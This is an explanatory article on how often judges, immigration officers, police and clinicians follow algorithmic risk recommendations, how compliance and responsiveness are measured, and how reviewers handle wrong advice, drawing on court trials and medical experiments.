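# Do human reviewers follow AI recommendations, and does their compliance last?

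## What it means to follow a recommendation, and how it is measured

In many courts, banks and clinics, a person makes the final decision after receiving advice from an algorithm. A statistical model estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or a defendant to miss a court date. The system turns that estimate into a recommended action, which a loan officer or judge accepts or rejects. Institutions keep a person in this role partly to preserve human agency and accountability, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The algorithm's effect on decisions therefore depends on whether that person follows its recommendations and continues to follow them over time. The best field evidence comes from American criminal courts, especially from the short hearings where a judge decides whether someone just arrested will wait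 for trial at home or in jail.

### A hearing with a printout

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court rules require that an arrested person who is still in jail see a judicial officer within about two days. The judicial officer has a sworn police account of the incident. The defence lawyer may mention a job, a family or how long the person has lived nearby, and the prosecutor may mention past convictions. Some hearings also include a printout of risk scores and a recommendation. For example, it might rate the person 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime and 3 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, and recommend cash bail, which is money the person must deposit to go free. The judicial officer can order cash bail or accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return that costs nothing, and is free to ignore the printout.

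Such decisions take minutes and can keep people in jail for months. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The Dane County printout shows scores and a recommendation, which come from two separate instruments. The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up weighted points for nine factors drawn from age and criminal history and leaves out race and gender. The recommendation comes from the Decision Making Framework (DMF), which combines the scores with local policy, state law and county resources. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, stress that the PSA itself recommends nothing. Its scoring is the same everywhere,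 while each jurisdiction can write its own framework.

A *prediction* is the algorithm's estimate of how likely an outcome is, such as a missed court date. A *recommendation* is the action the system proposes after applying a policy choice, usually a cut-off, to the prediction. Changing the cut-off can therefore change the recommendation without changing the prediction. Kentucky, for example, began in March 2011 to score defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist of twelve questions (seven points for a case already pending, two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse) and labelled 0–5 low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had until then released only about 32% on those terms. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates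 that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

The judge in these examples is the *reviewer*, the person who receives an algorithm's output and has the authority to accept or reject it. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. The *compliance rate* is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. A reviewer who receives only a prediction, such as a score of 5 out of 6, has nothing to comply with because a score does not name an action. The policy's designers choose the cut-off that turns a score into a recommendation, so compliance can be low on the day a policy starts simply because they wanted something different from what reviewers were already doing.

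These are simple tools. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that most risk instruments in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The definitions above and the arithmetic below apply to any system that proposes an action, including a language model, but the rates are harder to generalize. A judge can read the PSA's nine inputs in a minute and roughly guess the score, which is seldom possible with a large model. A language model's output can also include a fluent argument for its advice, which a points system does not provide.

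### Why the raw compliance rate misleads

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges before and after elections. In their online appendix, Angelova and colleagues describe a sample of 38,953 hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases. Of those defendants 67% went free before trial, as did 88% of the defendants for whom the tool recommended release. Multiplying out gives the share of all cases in each cell:

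| | Tool recommends detention | Tool recommends release |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant detained | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Defendant released | 13.4% | 70.4% |

The decision matches the recommendation in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so the compliance rate is 0.20 × 0.33 + 0.80 × 0.88, or 77%. This is consistent with the 23% override rate in the appendix.

The judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 77% of cases, but this does not by itself show that they followed its advice. The tool recommended release in 80% of cases, and the judges released 84% of defendants. A judge who never looked at the tool and released 84% of defendants at random would still match the recommendation in 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 of cases, or 70%. A judge who released everyone would match it in 80% of cases, more often than the real judges did, while overriding every recommendation to detain. When most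 recommendations and most decisions favour the same outcome, the two will usually match even if the reviewer ignores the tool.

One remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Chance gives 70.4%, which leaves 29.6 points of possible agreement above it. The judges achieved 6.6 of those points, and dividing 6.6 by 29.6 gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.22. Kappa is 0 when two sets of decisions agree only as often as chance would produce, as with the judge who releases everybody, and 1 when they always agree. By this measure, the 55 judges and the tool agreed rather weakly.

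Another remedy is to calculate a separate compliance rate for each kind of recommendation, called a *conditional compliance rate*. Here, the rate is 88% when the tool recommended release and 33% when it recommended detention. The second rate is more informative because it covers the cases in which the tool recommended something different from what judges usually do.

The three compliance rates also measure different acts, because researchers code the decision differently. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they left jail at any time before the case ended. Someone who raised the bail money after a week therefore counts as released, so part of what looks like judicial override may reflect defendants' ability to pay. Researchers compare signature bonds with cash bail in Dane County, and money bail with no money bail in Kentucky, regardless of whether the defendant got out.

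Most people want to know how much the recommendation changes the decision, which is called *responsiveness*. Even a corrected rate doesn't measure this. Judges and risk tools both look at criminal history, so they will agree on many cases independently, and no count of matching decisions can separate that agreement from the recommendation's effect. To measure responsiveness, the researcher has to find out what the reviewer would have decided without the advice.

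### Ways to measure responsiveness

Random assignment does this most directly. In the Dane County trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge the printout only when the number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not predict the numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group. The researchers could compute the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

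Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Counts in an earlier version of the paper show how often decisions match a recommendation by coincidence. The decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (70%) when it was hidden and in 716 of 948 (76%) when it was shown. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.30 in the hidden cases and 0.43 in the others. Even the 0.30 is higher than the 0.22 in the larger bail sample, where the tool was in use. The courts and cases differ, so this does not prove that judges in the larger sample ignored their tool, but the 0.22 is not evidence that it influenced them.

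The trial also shows why researchers should look at decisions separately by type of advice. With the printout, compliance rose from 85% to 89% for signature bond recommendations and from 43% to 52% for cash bail recommendations. These increases have opposite effects on the number of signature bonds, which was 705 both with and without the printout, so comparing only the totals would miss them. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final summary of the full trial, reports that the printout cut signature bonds from 58% to 45% among people scoring 5 for new criminal activity.

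Random assignment also has limits. The printout combined scores, a recommendation and a summary of criminal history, so the 5.6 points measure the effect of the whole printout. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could see it too, and some of the effect may have come through their arguments. A judge who reads the tool's advice in half of all cases may also apply its logic to the rest, which would make the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume there is no such spillover, and they analyse only each person's first case to make that assumption more plausible. The 5.6 points are also a net figure, so if the advice moved some decisions towards the recommendation and others away from it, the share of decisions it changed was larger.

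Few courts will agree to assign recommendations at random. Where a recommendation changes at a fixed score, researchers can instead compare people just on either side of the line, who should be nearly alike. In Kentucky after June 2011, defendants who scored 13 had a recommendation of no money bail and those who scored 14 had none. Albright estimates that scoring 13 rather than 14 made release without money bail 12.7 percentage points more likely. But judges were also told that defendants who scored 13 were moderate risk and those who scored 14 were high risk, and around 40% of the first group had a prior felony conviction, compared with around 60% of the second. The labels existed before the recommendation did, and in the months before the recommendation began, the gap between the two scores was already 6.5 points. That leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, a rise of roughly 40% over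 the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who were released without money bail. This method measures the effect only for cases close to the line, and most Kentucky defendants scored well below it.

To cover those, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation in either period, as a comparison group. Release without money bail rose by about 15 points from a base of 31% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the recommendation's effect with the effects of any other changes in Kentucky that summer. Because she had a comparison group, Albright only had to assume that nothing else affected the lower-risk cases alone.

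That is still a lot to assume about a bill of about 150 pages. The law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright dropped those offences from the data. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. This change is harder to adjust for, because some judges may have been hearing the label for the first time. To estimate its effect, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 9.9 points after the law and about 2 points smaller before it, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30–40% for cases near the high-risk line. Because the scoring method changed in March 2011, she had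 less than three months of usable data from before the law, which is not much for judging whether the two groups had been moving in parallel.

The last approach is to record the reviewer's own judgment, show the advice, and see whether the answer changes. This is the only design that shows a reviewer switching in an individual case, since the others are used to infer an average from groups. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. However, people who have just given an answer may defend it, so the procedure can alter the behaviour it measures. Participants in such experiments are also mostly lay people judging short written descriptions, and their answers don't affect anyone's liberty. To use this design in a busy court, judges would have to decide every case twice.

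Each of these designs measures the compliance rate over a particular period, and that rate can change while the tool stays the same. Angelova and colleagues, for instance, found that judges followed detention recommendations much more often just before an election and returned to their usual practice soon after. *Public scrutiny* is attention from voters, the press or spectators that makes mistakes harmful to the reviewer. *Accountability* is the narrower expectation that the reviewer will have to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish them. Either may raise compliance for a while. *Durable compliance* is a change in the compliance rate that persists after the pressure or novelty that produced it has passed. To detect it, researchers have to keep measuring after the election is over or the new software has become routine.

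### Outcomes that nobody observes

Following a recommendation more often is only worthwhile if the recommendation is right. *Over-reliance*, also called automation bias, means following a wrong recommendation when the reviewer could have decided correctly. *Selective compliance*, which most advocates of human review hope for, means following recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. To tell the two apart, a researcher must know which recommendations were wrong. In bail cases this is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

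If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and the person is arrested again, the mistake is on record, but if the judge detains someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, nobody can observe the mistake because the person was never released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can see. McKay points out that lenders and psychiatric hospitals face the same asymmetry. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

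Judges react to things that no database records, such as a threat described in the police report or a relative who comes to court to vouch for the defendant. If they detain partly on those grounds, detained defendants differ from released ones with the same score, so researchers cannot safely assume that the two groups would have behaved alike. Some researchers therefore use courts that assign cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the later conduct of those people supplies some of the missing outcomes. For defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, researchers can only make assumptions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also uses random assignment to estimate how often judges' overrides improve on the tool.

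The Dane County trial offers a neater solution, at least for comparing decisions made with and without the printout. Of the 943 people whose judge had no printout, 494 (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new criminal activity on record. With the printout, it was 503 of 948 (53.1%). Because the groups were assigned at random, each should contain about the same proportion of people who would have no new criminal activity on a signature bond. With the printout, 0.7 percentage points more of the group were such people and received one, so about 0.7 points fewer had to post cash bail needlessly. This difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison works even though nobody can say how many such mistakes there were in either group. However, it assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, a judge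 told a defendant about the score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. For a system in which the tool decides alone, the same data give only a range of possible error rates.

Even complete outcome data would not show who was right in every disagreement between a reviewer and a tool. A judge passing sentence may consider retribution or deterrence, which a prediction of rearrest does not cover, so an override on those grounds is not a forecasting error. Bail is easier to study because the law in many places limits judges largely to considering the risks of flight and new crime. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of new crime, since it depends on where the police look and many crimes go unreported. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in missed court dates, which do not depend on police activity.

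## How often officials follow risk recommendations in practice

Officials follow risk recommendations at widely different rates. In a study by Angelova and colleagues, bail judges followed 88% of recommendations to release and 33% of recommendations to detain. Officers in the American immigration system did the opposite, accepting nearly every recommendation to detain and rejecting most recommendations to release. Spanish police reportedly keep the software's rating in about 95% of domestic violence cases. Judges in Pennsylvania hardly look at the state's sentencing tool.

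### Immigration detention in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides within 48 hours of taking someone into custody whether to hold that person while the deportation case proceeds. In January 2013 it gave officers nationwide a program for this decision, the Risk Classification Assessment. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how the program combines criminal and immigration records with answers from an interview about matters such as family, address and permission to work. It adds up weighted points to rate the person low, medium or high for danger to the public and for risk of flight. At first, each pair of ratings led to one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The officer agrees or gives reasons for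 disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The law requires detention for some people whatever their risk (about a third of those in the New York office's records), so the recommendation matters only for the rest.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied what officers did before and after June 2017, when ICE stopped the program from recommending release. He found that before the change, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. He knows of no court where judges follow detention recommendations so consistently.

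Koulish and Evans analysed 33,413 cases that ICE's New York City office handled between 2013 and 2019. From February 2015, ICE's risk assessment program recommended release only for people it rated low for both danger and flight risk. ICE detained about two-thirds of these people without bond, so it followed roughly one release recommendation in three.

A low overall rate of disagreement can hide frequent rejection of release recommendations. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examined 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers disagreed with the program in about 30% of cases around the end of 2012 and in a little over 15% a year later, while the same version was in use. By 2016 the rate had fallen to about 4%, before rising to almost 14% as the presidential election approached. Even when the rate was 4%, officers could still have been rejecting most release recommendations,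 because by then few people could score low enough to receive one.

Some of the long decline in disagreement came from changes to the program, which went through 19 versions at ICE in those years. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the program by how often supervisors overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to move the recommendations towards what supervisors already wanted. Such changes raise the compliance rate even if no officer decides a case differently. The designers changed the points, the severity attached to particular offences and the boundaries between low, medium and high. Drug possession, for example, had counted as a minor offence, but from 2015 it produced a medium danger rating and a recommendation of detention without bond.

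ICE also removed whole categories of recommendations from the program, including bond in February 2015. The New York office set bond for 1,111 of the 5,159 people it detained in 2013, but for only 1 of 1,525 in 2016. The government changed its enforcement priorities at about the same time, so officers were deciding about a different mix of people, but that is unlikely to explain why bond almost disappeared. Officers may have been obeying a policy against bond that the program merely put into effect.

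ICE's risk assessment tool stopped recommending release on June 5, 2017. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said that it had removed the option to match a presidential order against "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date and found that releases, with or without bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers overrode that advice only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse the releases that officers ordered.

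Comparing releases before and after a single date removes most of the influence of slower changes, such as the wider arrests that began in February 2017, but it cannot separate the effects of changes that ICE made on the same day. The new version also scored flight risk differently and referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and Hausman could not measure how much of the fall came from the new scores rather than the new recommendations. Even so, releases fell by about half, which is surprising because officers had rejected most advice to release. Reviewers who usually reject a kind of advice can still depend on it in the minority of cases where they accept it.

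In New York, officers' decisions had started to change before ICE changed the tool. Koulish and Evans found that the override rate for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. It dropped in June, once the tool no longer recommended release for anyone. Data from June onwards would show close agreement between officers and the tool, but not that ICE had just changed the tool to match the officers' decisions.

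More recent figures cover releases but not overrides. The Deportation Data Project found that 35% of people with no criminal conviction and no removal order before their arrest left detention within 60 days in the last six months of the Biden administration. In 2025 the share fell to 7%. Some people get out because an immigration judge later reviews ICE's decision, so neither figure shows how often officers accepted the program's recommendations.

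### Police risk ratings in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, a police officer asks her set questions and enters the answers into a program, VioGén, which rates the risk of further abuse from none to extreme. Each rating comes with protective measures, so an officer who keeps the rating also accepts the recommended measures. Officers may raise the rating if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases.

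The same 95% figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms. Eticas may have taken it from the earlier study, so the match is weak confirmation. Eticas had offered the Spanish ministry a free and confidential audit since 2018, but the ministry did not accept. In 2021, Eticas tried to reconstruct the system from outside, with help from the Ana Bella Foundation and interviews with women who had used it. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Eticas adds that officers raised even fewer ratings when they felt overworked, and cautions that its sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

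Eticas concludes that officers are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. A 95% acceptance rate alone cannot establish that, for the same reason that a 77% match could not show that bail judges followed their tool. Officers also record the answers that the program uses to calculate the rating, so the rating may already reflect some of their own judgment. The acceptance rate for each risk level is missing. If most women receive low ratings, the 5% that officers changed could include many of the dangerously low ratings or almost none of them.

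As of August 2024, the Spanish government had published no comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In January 2025, the government announced a major overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The 95% figure is more than ten years old and describes a system that the government has since decided to change.

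### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool, and the courts received it in July 2020. The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument adds points for age, gender, past convictions, the current offence and any juvenile record, up to a total of 18. Judges never see the total. If the total is low or high, the sentencing form says "Additional Information", which means the judge is advised to order a report on the defendant's background before sentencing. If it is in the middle, the form says "NA". The commission hoped the reports would help judges identify people suited to an alternative sentence.

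For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials about how the tool worked in practice. Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report.

Judges may prefer not to admit that a program influences them. One told Pruss that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Pruss also discloses that she has campaigned against such technology. But the commission's own data support her findings, since judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool arrived. Few of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but those who did probably knew more about risk tools than the rest, so the others are unlikely to have used this one more.

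Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason for ignoring the tool. Judges already had fixed habits about ordering reports. Some ordered one after every trial, others only in serious cases, and others almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports useful, because in many counties, including Philadelphia, they contained little a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or longer, and a defendant facing a minor sentence might spend that time in jail. Several judges did not know where on the form to find the recommendation. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the tool was in use in their county. The commission had promised six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

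Years of public opposition had also led the commission to remove most of the tool's content, including its most controversial features, such as the display of the risk score. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements, most of them hostile, and many critics warned of racial bias. The remaining version gave judges very little information. Over half said they would have liked different information, such as how various sentences affect reoffending. Four judges actively supported other risk tools, but only one of them regularly looked at this one.

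A compliance rate for Pennsylvania would be nearly meaningless, because a judge who orders a report in every case would match every "Additional Information" recommendation without reading any of them, and a judge who never orders reports would match none. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool for the commission and projected that it would make counties more alike in how often they order reports. Pruss points out that the researchers assumed judges would always follow the tool.

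### What reviews of court research find

Few courts ignore a risk tool as thoroughly as Pennsylvania's did, but these tools often have only a weak influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They also report that judges frequently override the tools, and they find no evidence that judges use them as a substitute for thinking.

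The evidence for frequent overrides comes mainly from three American studies: the Dane County trial, Angelova and colleagues' work on bail, and Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia. For the effects of risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rely partly on a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, who combined 22 observational studies and found lower incarceration where courts used a tool, with an odds ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, a court that had been jailing half of its defendants would jail about 39% of them, which is a substantial reduction, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it small. The finding still calls for caution because Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial, whose design is much stronger, found no significant difference in the rate of mistaken decisions.

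Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their review has limits. They did not try to find every relevant study, covered mainly publications in English from 2010 to 2025, and drew overwhelmingly on American data. They also covered only criminal justice decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, which leaves out immigration officers and police officers assessing victims. Their finding of frequent overrides therefore concerns American judges, while the highest rates of acceptance come from other occupations.

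Almost all the tools behind these figures are weighted checklists, and none is a language model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

### Advice that matches existing practice

Bail judges and immigration officers differ most sharply in the kind of advice they reject. Separate rates for following lenient and harsh advice are available, at least roughly, for four groups of reviewers. Lenient advice means release, a signature bond or, in Virginia, diversion to a sentence outside prison or jail, and harsh advice means the opposite. The Virginia rates are from Stevenson and Doleac's study, as reported by Hausman.

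| Reviewers | Period | Cases | Lenient advice followed | Harsh advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in the sample of Angelova and colleagues | 2016–2019 | 38,953 | 88% | 33% |
| Dane County judges with the printout | First year of the trial | 948 | 89% | 52% |
| Virginia sentencing judges | – | – | 43% | 73% |
| ICE officers | Before June 2017 | – | Well under 50% | Nearly 100% |

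One explanation is that reviewers accept advice when it matches what their institution already does. The bail judges in the first row released 84% of defendants, whereas ICE released about 10% of the people it processed. In both places, reviewers usually accepted advice to do what they normally did and rejected advice to do the opposite. The Virginia judges also fit this explanation, since they imposed prison or jail more often than diversion and followed harsh advice more often than lenient advice. Bail judges are not simply more lenient than other officials. In Kentucky they had normally required money bail, and even after the state began recommending release without it, they granted such release in only about 46% of the cases covered, by Albright's estimates.

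This pattern, like a high overall compliance rate, could appear even if nobody read the advice. A better measure of the connection between advice and decisions is how much more often people receive the lenient outcome when the tool recommends it than when it doesn't. The difference is 21 percentage points in the large bail sample (88% against 67%) and 16 points in Virginia (43% against 27%).

The gap was probably larger for ICE. In New York, ICE officers followed about a third of release recommendations, and officers generally released almost nobody whom the program recommended detaining, which suggests a gap of around 30 points. By this measure, immigration officers' decisions tracked their tool at least as closely as judges' decisions tracked theirs, even though the officers rejected most release recommendations.

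Part of each gap is coincidence, because officials sometimes make the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. In the Dane County trial, when judges had the tool's printout, they gave signature bonds 41 percentage points more often if the tool recommended them than if it did not. Without the printout, the gap was still 28 points, about two-thirds as large.

Existing practice is a good guide to which advice reviewers will reject most often, but advice that goes against it can still change some decisions. Pennsylvania and ICE are consistent with the idea that reviewers accept only what they were already inclined to do. Pennsylvania's tool asked judges to reconsider a habit they had no interest in changing, while ICE's 2017 revision moved the advice closer to the usual decision, and officers went along with it. But in Kentucky, lenient bail decisions increased by about 15 points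 after the state recommended something judges had seldom done. In Dane County, the printout raised compliance more for cash bail, the less common decision, than for signature bonds, although compliance with cash bail recommendations also started much lower and had more room to rise.

It is hard to tell why officers keep VioGén's ratings, because the published figures do not separate low ratings from high ones or show what officers did before the program existed. If officers keep about 95% of ratings at every level, the reason is probably not that the ratings match what they already did, since the program recommends little protection for some women and a great deal for others.

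Hausman suggests that immigration officers may accept advice to detain because they lack the independence of judges and answer to supervisors. Spanish police officers also answer to superiors, which might help explain their high rate of acceptance. But the immigration officers rejected most advice to release, so having a supervisor does not make people follow a tool whatever it recommends.

The history of the ICE program suggests that compliance also depends on whether headquarters and local offices want the same outcome. According to Koulish and Calvo, the Obama administration introduced the program to steer officers towards less punitive decisions. Many officers opposed this approach, and supervisors, who had the final say, also preferred tougher outcomes, so both resisted lenient recommendations. By June 2017 headquarters favoured detention too, and the New York office overrode the program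 less often as soon as it stopped recommending release. The habits of the office making the decision predicted compliance better than the policy headquarters had built into the tool.

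## What people do when the recommendation is wrong

To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases with a known correct answer, because how often officials follow a tool does not show whether they catch its mistakes. Researchers usually create these cases in experiments, by planting errors in the advice or by using a real system that makes mistakes.

### Pathologists and a fallible counting program

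Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates, usually by eye, what percentage of the cells on a tissue slide are cancerous. If the true percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation. Pathologists often disagree on these estimates. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who do this work, over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated it again for the same images, this time with a prediction from an image-recognition program. The program was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

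The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side when the program's prediction was wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right side when the prediction was correct.

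The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the program was right, so experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. However, the program may not have caused all 38 reversals, because people who estimate the same slide twice will sometimes land on different sides of 25% anyway. No group repeated the task without the program to show how often this happens. Rosbach and colleagues note that a 2012 review found similar rates, from 6% to 11%, in other medical specialties.

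The experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points without the program to 11.7 with it when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown. Some of this improvement could come from practice, since the assisted round always came second. Mean error can fall even when harmful reversals outnumber helpful ones, because an estimate can move closer to the true figure without crossing the 25% line.

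Since the answers are percentages, researchers can also measure partial acceptance. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The pathology experts moved towards the program's poor predictions as well as its good ones, though less far towards the poor ones. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. On a slightly modified version of this measure, the experts averaged 0.51, while people in other advice experiments typically give advice a weight of about 0.3.

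There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the mean error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the harm worse, as they did in their first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). But with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that experts relied on the program more when rushed, because the average weight they gave it across nearly all the estimates rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts gave it less weight.

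### A heart-sound program that stopped working

The pathology program was equally unreliable throughout. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, instead tested whether doctors notice when a reliable tool starts to fail. Their 48 participants were 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had edited its advice by hand so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

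Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so every wrong answer agreed with the advice, and participants agreed with it 42% of the time. They would have made some of these errors without the advice. Half the participants also gave an answer before seeing the advice. These first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the system got worse, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers people gave with the system's help.

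In the first block of the heart-sound trial, by contrast, the system was right 90% of the time and participants 81%, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. They rejected some good advice and later accepted a lot of bad advice, which is the opposite of selective compliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

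Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

People notice errors much more often when the task is easy. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified samples of dark and light cells and made almost no mistakes on most of them. But biased AI advice led them to misclassify the samples on which it was wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) used a similar task. Of the participants warned about AI errors, 93% later said they had detected some, compared with 82% of those who weren't warned. But the more often people accepted the biased advice, the more helpful they found the AI. Reviewers can therefore know that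 a tool makes mistakes and still miss many of them.

The heart-sound trial was harsher than ordinary practice in some ways. The system failed within a single session, and in the last block the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong. The effect of the mismatched pictures can't be separated from the effect of the wrong advice. The trial was easier than practice in other ways, because participants had no other patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

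### Forming a view first

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the advice, so that they treat it as a second opinion. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to work this way and 24 to see the advice first. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, those who answered first accepted 48% of the wrong advice, compared with 35% for the others. With groups this small, the 13-point gap is less than two standard errors, so the evidence that answering first does harm is weak, but the trial gives no reason to think it helped.

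Disagreement with the system may have made participants doubt themselves. In the last block, the system contradicted every correct first answer and confirmed every wrong one. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the trial, even though those answers did not become less accurate. This confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgment instead of the system.

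If this is right, committing to an answer helps only people who are confident enough to keep it when the system disagrees. The pathology experiment offers some support, since experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates later gave the program slightly less weight. In the heart-sound trial, almost half the participants reported no professional experience, although Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to the results. Results from a system that is always wrong are also a poor guide to one that is wrong once in twenty cases, because the more accurate system would seldom contradict a good first answer.

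### Wrong grades from a colleague or an algorithm

Everyone in the heart-sound trial believed the advice came from AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have accepted the same bad advice from a colleague. Testing that requires presenting identical advice under both labels, as *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a checklist that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong. It was too harsh for students with four right answers, who deserved 8, and too lenient for those with one, who deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or an algorithm, then asked the teacher to grade the work.

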